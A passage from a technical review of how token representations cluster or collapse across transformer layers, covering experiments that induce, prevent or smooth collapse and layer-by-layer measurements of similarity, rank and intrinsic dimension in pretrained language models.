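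Pham and colleagues conclude that convergence harms performance, using "convergence" to mean that tokens shrink toward the origin rather than cluster in direction. With $V=-I$, unnormalised tokens shrink, but tokens on the sphere repel one another. In the divergence regime, tokens form groups whose members point the same way. The constraint that performs better is therefore the one that favours directional clusters, so the experiment does not support the idea that clusters are harmful.

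The study also compares two ways of encoding word order. Absolute encoding adds a vector $p_i$ to the token at position $i$. If every attention layer adds it, then $x_i+p_i$ satisfies the original equation, and tokens that would have shrunk to the origin instead converge to $-p_i$, which encodes only their positions in the text.

Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. In a simulation, it turned shrinking into growth. Pham and colleagues then added a learned negative multiple of the identity to the score matrix of a rotary model, which lowers the scores between similar tokens. Test perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 32.35 to 32.09. The standard deviations were about 0.17, so this gain is less certain than the one on EnWik8, where bits per character fell from 1.295 to 1.288.

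### Driving a network into rank collapse

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, induced a far more severe change by weakening the residual connection during training. Their language models had 12 or 24 layers, a width of 128 and 9 to 11 million parameters. Each attention or feed-forward block computed

$$x\leftarrow\alpha x+\text{Block}(\text{Norm}(x)).$$

The factor $\alpha$ stayed at 1 for 1,500 training steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000. The weights kept training as the residual connection weakened, which avoids much of the mismatch that arose when Dong and colleagues removed residual connections from an already trained BERT.

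Hofmann and Mäder subtracted the mean token from every token and measured the stable rank of the result, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They counted a value below 1.5 in the last layer as collapse, while healthy networks had values near 8. Any two tight clusters also give a stable rank of 1, so this value alone does not prove that the tokens are useless.

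The loss provides stronger evidence of harm. The collapsed networks had losses of 7.55 to 7.63 nats, compared with 7.64 for a model that uses only how often each token occurs, so they had lost almost all use of context.

Ten runs collapsed, but two of the 12-layer networks recovered on their own before treatment. Hofmann and Mäder counted a network as recovered when its stable rank returned to half the healthy value. They saved checkpoints of the other eight networks and trained copies of each for another 4,000 steps under different treatments. A replication with new random seeds produced ten more collapsed networks.

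| Treatment | Recovered, first experiment | Recovered, replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Any of the added loss terms, $\alpha$ kept at 0.02 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ set at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ set at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ set at once to 0.6 | 8 of 8 | – |

Undoing the collapse required a much stronger residual connection than preventing it. The networks collapsed when $\alpha$ fell to between 0.02 and 0.03. When $\alpha$ was then raised gradually, the 24-layer networks recovered only once it was back at 1. Staying collapsed for longer also made recovery harder. None of the 24-layer networks recovered if they spent another 500 steps or more in the collapsed state before $\alpha$ was set to 0.3.

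Even after the residual connection was restored and the rank recovered, the networks' losses remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats above those of healthy networks at the same training step. The median gap of 0.44 nats corresponds to 55% higher perplexity, although training time lost during the collapse may explain part of the gap.

### Why a loss on the tokens did not repair them

An added loss term can reward a network for more varied tokens. Let $Q$ be the square root of the stable rank minus 1, which is zero at full collapse. Hofmann and Mäder compared a penalty that depends on $Q^2$ with a "hinge" that depends on $Q$. The slope of $Q^2$ is proportional to $Q$, so the penalty pushes less as the tokens collapse, while the slope of the hinge stays constant.

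The hinge had a substantial gradient, about 9% as large as the main task's and about 31% as large at four times the strength, but it failed as completely as the penalty. Even at ten times the strength and without the usual gradient clipping, it repaired none of the eight networks.

Hofmann and Mäder attribute the failure to tiny gradients on the query and key matrices. The network must change these matrices to stop averaging the tokens and make them distinct again. But Noci and colleagues showed, for untrained networks, that these matrices receive almost no gradient when the tokens are nearly identical. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the task gradient on these matrices was below $10^{-6}$ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks.

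The hinge mainly affected the early layers. In the 12-layer networks, its gradient on the attention weights was 0.34 in the first layer but only 0.0006 in the last, because a layer can increase differences between tokens only if its input already has some. By the end of the hinge runs, the hinge had restored variety among the tokens in the first layer, where the stable rank was 8 to 9, but the following layers reduced the rank to between 1.6 and 2.7 by the middle of the network.

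Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the task gradient on the query and key matrices by a factor of about ten million before any weight changed. In 14 of the 18 networks, the rank was still below the recovery threshold at that point, so recovery required further training. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradients, because raising $\alpha$ also removed the cause of the collapse, whereas every loss term was tested with the residual connection kept at 2% of its normal strength.

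Results from a different disturbance partly support the explanation. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate of eight healthy 24-layer networks by 16 for 200 steps, with $\alpha=1$. The rank collapsed, but gradients still reached the query and key matrices, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. At 32 times the normal rate, none recovered within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising. The increase in loss predicted how long recovery took after the burst, but the size of the query and key gradient did not.

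This kind of persistent collapse is not known to occur in ordinary training. At $\alpha=0.03$, every 12-layer network kept its rank. With the residual connection intact, neither extreme weight decay nor large initial weights produced a collapse. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that residual connections protect a network effectively than that working language models are at risk of collapse.

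### Heads that smooth tokens

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, gave networks a more direct way to bring tokens together. A Laplacian head replaces the usual attention matrix $P$ with $I-P$, so each token receives its difference from the attention-weighted average. Training determines whether the layer adds or subtracts this difference, so the head can enlarge or shrink it.

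For example, suppose two one-coordinate tokens start at 1.5 and 0.5, and the attention matrix is the one from the eigenvalue example, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 1.1 and 0.9, so the Laplacian head returns 0.4 and −0.4. Multiplying by −0.5 and adding the result moves the tokens to 1.3 and 0.7. Their mean stays at 1, while their difference falls by 40%. In the eigenvalue example, the ordinary head with $H=0.5$ increased both the mean and the difference.

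Zhang and Papyan replaced some or all of the heads in every layer, which adds no parameters, and trained each version with the same recipe as its baseline. The table gives the best result for each task.

| Task and model | Ordinary heads | Best version with Laplacian heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, ViT-B | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12 heads) |
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12) |
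| Text, bits per byte, 135 million parameters | 0.8775 | 0.8741 (all heads) |
| Text, bits per byte, 477 million parameters | 0.7624 | 0.7570 (all heads) |
| Text, bits per byte, 1.45 billion parameters | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (all heads) |
| ImageNet accuracy after training without labels, ViT-S | 72.08% | 73.34% (3 of 6) |

The relative improvement on text grew with model size, from 0.4% to 0.9%. The language models also generally scored higher on 22 other tasks.

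In the image classifiers, Laplacian heads reduced the differences between patches of the same image and increased the separation between classes. Mean cosine similarity also rose more steeply with depth. In language models, the tokens of a text occupied fewer directions, and tokens with the same next word became easier to separate from the rest. Zhang and Papyan did not expect all the tokens to merge, because a language model has to predict a different next token at most positions.

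Increasing smoothing by using more Laplacian heads did not always improve results. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.73% with three Laplacian heads to 82.32% with twelve, although both beat the baseline. For outlining objects in images, making three of the six heads Laplacian raised the score from 30.27 to 32.11, but making all six Laplacian gave 30.04. The experiments also do not establish that smoothing caused the gains, because a Laplacian head changes both what the layer can compute and how similar its tokens become.

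### A classifier that works by clustering

A classifier can also rely mainly on clustering. *Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and Its Role in Sentiment Analysis* (Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2024) studies attention in the limit of infinite inverse temperature, where each token divides its attention equally among only the tokens with the highest score. The token's query sets a direction, and the token attends to whichever tokens lie farthest in that direction.

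"Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis" proves that, as the number of layers goes to infinity, normalised tokens converge to clusters determined by special tokens called leaders. The paper's classifier uses this clustering to judge whether a text is positive or negative, with less informative words gathering around leader words. If "wonderful" is a leader in a film review, neutral words that move toward it make the average token more clearly positive.

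This task suits clustering because the whole text needs only one label. Geshkovski and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model predicts missing words, a few clusters in the output could represent a few plausible answers. The classifier shows that attention can use clusters to classify text, but it was designed around the theorem, so it is not evidence that large language models classify text by the same method.

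### Attention that remembers earlier scores

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep tokens apart. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged one. One modern version has a hidden state that changes over time, and ordinary attention corresponds to the limit in which this state has no memory. Masumura and Taki restored the memory:

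$$H_\ell=\alpha'H_{\ell-1}+(1-\alpha')S_\ell.$$

Here $S_\ell$ contains the attention scores of layer $\ell$, and the layer applies softmax to $H_\ell$ instead of $S_\ell$. With $\alpha'=0.5$, the current scores have weight 1/2, those of the previous layer 1/4, and so on. The method also weights the residual connection by $\alpha$ and the attention output by $1-\alpha$. It adds no trained parameters.

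Doubly exponential collapse occurs because attention weights become more alike as the tokens do. Inheriting attention scores from earlier layers, where the tokens differed more, weakens this mechanism because the weights can stay different. Masumura and Taki derive an upper bound that decreases only exponentially, which allows for slower collapse but doesn't prove that it happens.

Their experiment without residual connections supports the slowdown, but also shows its limits. The table gives the accuracy of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10.

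| Layers | Ordinary attention | With hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 85.7% |
| 8 | 48.6% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is the accuracy of random guessing, so at 12 layers both versions failed completely.

In complete networks, the hidden state strongly reduced the number of nearly identical tokens. Masumura and Taki plotted the cosine similarities between tokens in GPT-2 Medium and a ViT-B image model. In the layers they show, the most common similarity with ordinary attention was 1. With the hidden state, this peak disappeared, although some layers still had a high average similarity.

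Performance usually improved too. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for GPT-2 Small and from 20.85 to 19.61 for GPT-2 Medium. The gains were only 1% to 2% for a LLaMA-style model on three text collections. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.07% to 77.06% for ViT-B with $\alpha=\alpha'=0.7$.

The hidden state did not always improve accuracy. The smallest vision transformer scored 72.0% or 72.6% on CIFAR-100 with it, depending on $\alpha$, and 73.1% without it. When Masumura and Taki reused their ImageNet model for other image datasets, accuracy rose on three but fell from 95.0% to 83.6% on a dataset of dog breeds.

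### Less clustering does not reliably improve performance

The closest comparison between the two approaches is on ViT-B with CIFAR-100. The hidden state made tokens less similar and raised accuracy from 75.4% to as much as 76.2%, while Laplacian heads gathered tokens by class and raised it from 75.1% to 77.0%. The training recipes differed, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. But accuracy rose with both, so similarity between tokens cannot by itself determine accuracy.

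Whether clustering hurts a network depends on which differences between tokens disappear. Zhang and Papyan point to earlier work on graph neural networks, which distinguishes smoothing that removes noise from smoothing that mixes classes. The patches of a cat photograph share one label, so making them more alike can help a classifier. But two words with different continuations must stay distinguishable, even if their vectors lie in a few directions. When collapse was induced, the networks lost these differences too, and their predictions became nearly independent of context.

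None of these experiments changes only clustering. Constraining $A$ limits which functions attention can learn, and the new heads and hidden states alter the computation. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Fedorov and colleagues has the same problem because the random value matrices, which outperformed identity matrices, also produced larger updates.

Most of the networks were also small. The collapse experiment used networks with at most 11 million parameters, and the GPT-2 and vision models with hidden states had at most 350 million. Only the study of Laplacian heads tested a language model above one billion parameters, and its largest model trained on about 17 billion tokens, far fewer than current commercial models use.

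## Measurements in pretrained language models, layer by layer

Researchers measure token clustering in a pretrained language model by running text through it, recording every token's vector after each layer and comparing the vectors. Dovonon and colleagues found that token similarity rose with depth in some trained networks and fell in others. Newer studies cover much larger models, but several of their measures are also affected by properties of the vectors unrelated to clustering.

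### The ALBERT histograms

Geshkovski and colleagues' evidence for their theory comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a 24-layer language model. They ran one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through it and plotted histograms of the inner products between all pairs of tokens at different layers. The share of pairs with an inner product near 1 grew all the way to the last layer, and it grew further when they ran the model to 48 layers.

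The fraction of token pairs in this peak gives a rough estimate of the number of clusters. If the tokens form $k$ tight clusters of equal size, about $1/k$ of all pairs lie within a cluster. A peak that grows from a tenth to a fifth of the pairs could therefore mean that ten clusters have merged into five, but it could also mean that stray tokens have joined existing clusters.

ALBERT is an unusually favourable case for the theory because, like SA, it applies the same rule in every layer and has no causal mask. Current models that generate text, called decoders, apply different rules in different layers and do have a causal mask. ALBERT also dates from 2019. A single paragraph doesn't show how much the result varies between texts.

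Another weakness of the run to 48 layers is that ALBERT was trained to make the tokens useful at the output of layer 24, and nothing in training discouraged them from merging later. The run therefore shows what happens when the trained layer keeps repeating, but not what ALBERT does in normal use.

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, extended the decoder Llama 2 7B past its trained depth. The inner products between its tokens rose, which they call a collapse of the representation. However, inner products also rise when the vectors grow longer, unless the vectors are first rescaled to length one. The paper reports that very few layers meet the assumptions of its theorems.

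### Similarity and rank in current decoders

Results for decoders at their normal depth are less uniform. *ShiftRAG* (2026), a paper on using language models to retrieve documents, measured Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The covariance between different tokens generally rose with depth, while effective rank fell or stayed low in the deeper layers. Models with additional training for retrieval collapsed more strongly in the late layers than the models they came from. Covariance, like inner products, can rise because vectors grow longer.

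*OrthoRank* (2025) measures how similar tokens are to the first token and to the token at position 50. In five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, similarity to the first token rose with depth, even for tokens far away from it. Similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. If all the tokens were gathering at one point, both similarities should rise.

The two trends are compatible because the other tokens can be moderately similar to the first token without being very similar to each other. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.3 with the first, that shared component contributes only $0.3^2=0.09$ to their cosine with each other. The first token's vector is also unusually long, which affects measurements of rank.

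### One very long token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracks the first token through six decoders: two Pythia models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. This token is usually a special beginning-of-text marker. On 7,500 school mathematics problems, the length of its vector typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that such extreme values appear within a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

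At the same layers, the entropy of the singular values dropped sharply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compute this entropy from the proportions $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the token matrix $X$. Squaring gives the largest singular value more weight than it has in effective rank.

Their theorem explains why a single long token has this effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value satisfies $\sigma_1^2\ge\|Xv\|^2$ for every vector $v$ of length one. Choosing $v$ along the first token gives

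$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$ is the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. One direction therefore accounts for at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$ of the total. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, this share is close to 1 even when $\alpha=0$.

For example, suppose 100 tokens are all at right angles to one another, the first with length $L$ and the other 99 with length 1. The singular values are then $L$ and 99 ones. Every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0, so no two point in similar directions.

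| Length $L$ of the first token | Effective rank | Same formula with squared singular values | Mean cosine of the other 99 tokens after subtracting the mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.001 | 0.99 |

By both versions of the rank, the tokens appear to have collapsed almost completely at $L=1{,}000$, although 99 of them have not changed. Without the first token, both ranks equal 99. Squaring the singular values can also change the conclusion. In the middle row, it lowers the rank from 19.7 to 1.1.

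The last column shows the effect of subtracting the mean without first removing the long token. At $L=1{,}000$, the mean has a component of length 10 along the first token. Subtracting it gives each of the other tokens a component of −10 in that direction, ten times its original length, so tokens that were at right angles now point in almost the same direction.

A first token with a large norm could also explain part of the effective rank of 3 to 4 that Kalvakolanu measured at layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2.

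To test whether the long token causes the drop in entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits but labels its plots "normalized", so the difference between them is more informative than the values themselves. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the token grows in several stages, and they had to suppress all of them to eliminate the drop.

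In SA, attention lowers the rank by clustering tokens, whereas in these decoders feed-forward layers lower it by lengthening the first token's vector. The low rank is temporary. In roughly the last 15% of the layers, the other tokens' vectors grow to more than a tenth of the first one's length, and the entropy rises again.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors at each layer and found that accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where the entropy was lowest. The low rank therefore does not mean that the other tokens have lost their content.

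### High attention with little attraction

The first token also receives a large share of the attention, an effect called an attention sink. In the middle layers of most of the six models, it received at least 30% of the average attention in nearly all heads. Such strong attention might seem to confirm the theorem that all tokens converge to the position of the first token in the causal model with an identity value matrix.

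The theorem's conclusion depends on the first token passing its full vector to the other tokens. In trained decoders, however, the first token's value vector is nearly zero, so a head that attends mainly to it adds almost nothing to the others.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the sinks as a way to stop tokens from mixing. As evidence, they report that attention is broad in the early layers and much narrower once the long token has formed. In the particle model, the interaction time is therefore shorter than the number of layers suggests, because heads that attend to a sink move the tokens very little. Removing the long token from Llama 3 8B also removed its sinks, but in some other models the sinks remained even though the drop in entropy disappeared.

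### A direction that all tokens share

A vector common to all tokens raises every cosine. Suppose each token is $x_i=m+z_i$, where $m$ is the shared vector and the $z_i$ are individual parts of length $s$, at right angles to $m$ and to one another. The cosine between any two tokens is then

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+s^2}.$$

If $m$ is twice as long as the individual parts, this equals 0.8, and subtracting $m$ lowers it to 0.

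Whether $m$ counts as clustering depends on its source. A model may add the same vector to its tokens regardless of the text, which is not evidence that the tokens of one text have moved closer together. But clustering also creates a shared vector, as in the Pre-LN model at $\beta=0$.

Subtracting the average token vector over many texts separates the two, leaving the part specific to each text. Subtracting each text's own mean instead would erase much of the predicted effect. If the resulting vectors had equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine would be $-1/(n-1)$ for $n$ tokens, however they were arranged.

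*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) provides a baseline by comparing the last tokens of 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles. The average cosine between tokens from different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. It hardly changed with depth, excluding the final layer, where an extra normalisation alters the vectors.

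Tokens from different prompts never attend to one another, so attraction cannot explain the cosine similarity between them. A value matrix with a dominant eigenvector could turn them in the same direction, but the similarity would then rise with depth, and it stays flat. A cosine of 0.8 between two tokens of one Pythia prompt is weak evidence of clustering, because tokens from unrelated texts can be just as similar.

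Within a single prompt, by contrast, the cosine between tokens can rise with depth. Schulte and Rügamer cite work by Viswanathan and colleagues that found this rise through the layers of Llama, and they expect it because tokens in the same prompt influence one another. These measurements are the relevant comparison for the particle model because its tokens all belong to one input, although the raw cosine can also reflect a growing vector that the tokens share.

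*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at neighbouring layers is often close to 1 in Llama and Qwen models. This compares each token only with itself, so it does not indicate whether different tokens are similar to each other.

### The intrinsic dimension of a prompt

Some measurements use the distances between nearby tokens instead of cosines. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* because the mean-field theory describes the tokens of a prompt as a single distribution. They estimated how many dimensions the tokens locally fill.

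In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ of a token grows like $r^D$, so including twice as many neighbours means multiplying $r$ by about $2^{1/D}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. For each token, the method divides the distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour by the distance to the second-nearest, then finds the $D$ that best fits these ratios.

Adding the same vector to every token does not change the estimated dimension, because the vector cancels in the distances between tokens. One token with a very large norm has little effect, since it is not a near neighbour of the others. The estimate also stays the same if all distances shrink by a common factor. Tokens could therefore contract almost to a single point without changing it, so it cannot establish whether they converge.

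The study used 2,244 texts from The Pile, each cut to 1,024 tokens, and four 32-layer decoders: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10, far below the 4,096 coordinates of each vector. It peaked in the early to middle layers and then fell, although in the example shown for OPT it peaked around layer 20.

When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the words of each text, the peak in dimension rose. Replacing words at random also raised the dimension, and in Llama the increase was already visible when they replaced 10% of the words. The relations between words in ordinary text therefore confine the tokens to fewer dimensions.

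SA cannot reproduce the effect of shuffling. Llama's initial vectors contain no information about position, so SA would produce the same cloud at every layer for the original and the shuffled text. In Llama, the cloud depends on word order because of the causal mask and the position-dependent attention scores.

### Dimension and surprisal

The dimension is also related to how well a model predicts the text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next word, averaged over a prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues found that prompts with a higher dimension tended to have higher surprisal in all four models, and that the correlation began in the early layers. For OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on which neighbours they used.

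Their explanation begins at the last layer, where a linear map turns each token's final vector into scores for all possible next words and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the final vectors vary in more dimensions, the scores can vary in more ways and the model's predictions tend to be less certain.

A simple calculation illustrates the idea. If one draws a probability distribution over $D$ words uniformly at random, its expected entropy is

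$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac1k-1,$$

which is 1.93 for ten words and 2.60 for twenty. Trained models do not draw their predictions this way, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a general proof is missing. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the scores' dimension and the average entropy of the predictions was 0.6.

In this result, tokens occupy fewer dimensions in texts that the model predicts better, so low dimension alone does not indicate collapse. In the networks that Hofmann and Mäder drove into rank collapse, however, low rank came with an almost complete loss of context.

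### What the estimated dimension measures

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not measure dimension in the strict sense. Each layer is a Lipschitz map, which can increase distances by at most a fixed factor and so cannot raise the dimension of a set. A rise in the estimates in the early layers therefore cannot be a rise in true dimension. A language model also has a finite vocabulary, and a finite set of points always has dimension zero.

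They found that the estimated dimension $D$ rises when the distances to near and farther neighbours become more similar. If the ratio of two such distances is modelled as $2^{1/D}$, a fall in the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05 raises the estimate from about 7 to 14. In their data, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variation is spread over perpendicular directions. The peak is therefore a real pattern in the spacing of the vectors, even if "dimension" is a misleading name for it.

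Schulte and Rügamer measured last tokens from different prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the estimate is typically around 40 for such tokens, compared with around 10 for tokens within a prompt. Shuffling the words lowers the estimate across prompts but raises it within one. A result about last tokens therefore cannot support or refute a claim about tokens within a prompt.

### Different kinds of words take different paths

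Averages over a whole prompt can hide differences between words. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension separately for eight word classes in 539 English documents. They compared two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, in which tokens can also attend to later words.

Function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, generally reached their highest dimension and contracted earlier than content words. In Gemma, for example, function words peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. In the last layers of all four models, the dimension estimates for the different classes moved closer together. The words themselves did not necessarily merge, since two separate clouds of tokens can have the same dimension.

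Vallisa and colleagues also measured how well a token's neighbours at one layer predict its neighbours at another. In the decoders, function words changed their neighbours most in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to the causal mask, because a determiner such as "the" comes before its noun and the model can relate the two only when it processes the noun.

This reorganisation does not fit simple clustering under SA with identity matrices, where tokens that start close together usually end up in the same cluster. For tokens to change neighbours, something else must influence them, such as learned weight matrices, feed-forward layers or positional information.

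The paths differ enough to identify a word's class. A classifier that knew only a token's dimension and neighbour changes at each layer, combined from all four models, distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy. With shuffled features, accuracy was 59.3%. (The paper's text gives 0.878 as an F1 score, but its results table lists it as accuracy and gives an F1 score of 0.830.)

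### Low rank in attention keys

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reports low rank in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but it measures the keys instead of the tokens. Each head's key is its key matrix times a token, and has only 64 to 256 coordinates in these models. Tokens that differ greatly can have nearly identical keys, because the key matrix may discard the directions in which the tokens differ.

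Balasubramanian measured the share of variation between keys that eight directions can explain, using 150 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. The measure uses distances between the keys after centring, so adding the same vector to every key does not change it. Balasubramanian compared the real keys with a shuffled version and with random Gaussian keys.

| Model | Real keys | Shuffled | Gaussian |
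|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 |

The real keys occupied fewer directions than either control in all nine models, but in Pythia 160M the shuffled keys accounted for most of the effect. Without the shuffled control, Pythia 160M would have looked like the strongest case of collapse among the nine in a low-rank measurement.

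The shuffled control is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as permuting token positions within each sequence while preserving the distribution of the keys. But reordering a fixed set of keys does not change the distances between them, so it cannot change the explained share. Either the shuffling must have altered the keys, or the calculation must have combined sequences before measuring them. Without knowing which, one cannot attribute the difference specifically to the meaning of the text.

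### Separating clustering from other effects

A convincing measurement would first remove all the token vectors with very large norms, since a model can have more than one, and then subtract a mean computed over many texts. A histogram of the cosines between the remaining vectors at each layer would show whether the tokens form groups.

Repeating the measurement on shuffled text would test how much cosine similarity depends on the relations between words. If similarity stayed the same after shuffling, it would more likely come from the choice of words or from vectors that the model adds to every text. Viswanathan and colleagues used this control for intrinsic dimension, but their result does not show how shuffling affects cosine similarity.

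Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy would separate the effects of training from those of architecture, which matters because the theorems on random weights predict clustering before training begins. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues came close to such a control by measuring Pythia models on a single prompt after 1 training step and at later stages. The long first token, the attention sink and the drop in entropy appeared together at around step 1,000 of 143,000, so this form of low rank comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

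The removal experiment in Llama addresses the long token and explains the apparent collapse in rank. It doesn't show whether the other tokens cluster, because it reports entropy, attention and length but not the cosines between those tokens.

### Fitting the model to a real network

Predicting when clusters should merge in a particular network requires its inverse temperature $\beta$ and the amount of model time its layers represent. None of these layer-by-layer studies reports a fitted value for either. Hayase and Karakida's learned inverse temperature can't be used as $\beta$, because it multiplies scores from learned query and key matrices, whereas $\beta$ in SA multiplies the cosine between tokens.

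Token similarity at the beginning and end of a network is not enough to determine both $\beta$ and the elapsed time. In the equiangular model with 1,024 tokens, the cosine similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 1.1 units of time at $\beta=0$ and about 3.9 at $\beta=10$, so the same two measurements fit either combination. A fit would also need the attention weights and the shape of the similarity curve between the two points. With Pre-LN, it would also have to account for the growing length of the token vectors.

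The table compares the main predictions with these measurements.

| Prediction | Evidence from pretrained models | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between tokens rises steadily with depth | It rises in ALBERT and within Llama prompts, but *OrthoRank* found no consistent trend relative to position 50 | Observed in some models and measures, contradicted as a general rule |
| The token matrix loses rank with depth | *ShiftRAG* reports low rank in deep layers; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an early drop and a late recovery | A steady fall contradicted in several decoders; the drop there comes largely from one long token |
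| Tokens form a few clusters | The ALBERT histogram fits this prediction for one paragraph; low intrinsic dimension does not imply clusters | Suggestive evidence from ALBERT, not established in current decoders |
| The closest pair of clusters merges first | Vallisa and colleagues found that tokens change their neighbours, but did not follow clusters | Not tested by these studies |
| Under a causal mask, tokens approach the first token | Similarity to the first token rises in Llama models, but its value vector is nearly zero | Trend observed, proposed cause doubtful |
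| Tokens contract more slowly under Pre-LN | Schulte and Rügamer found that token vectors grow longer with depth, as the prediction requires | Growth observed, contraction rate not tested by these studies |
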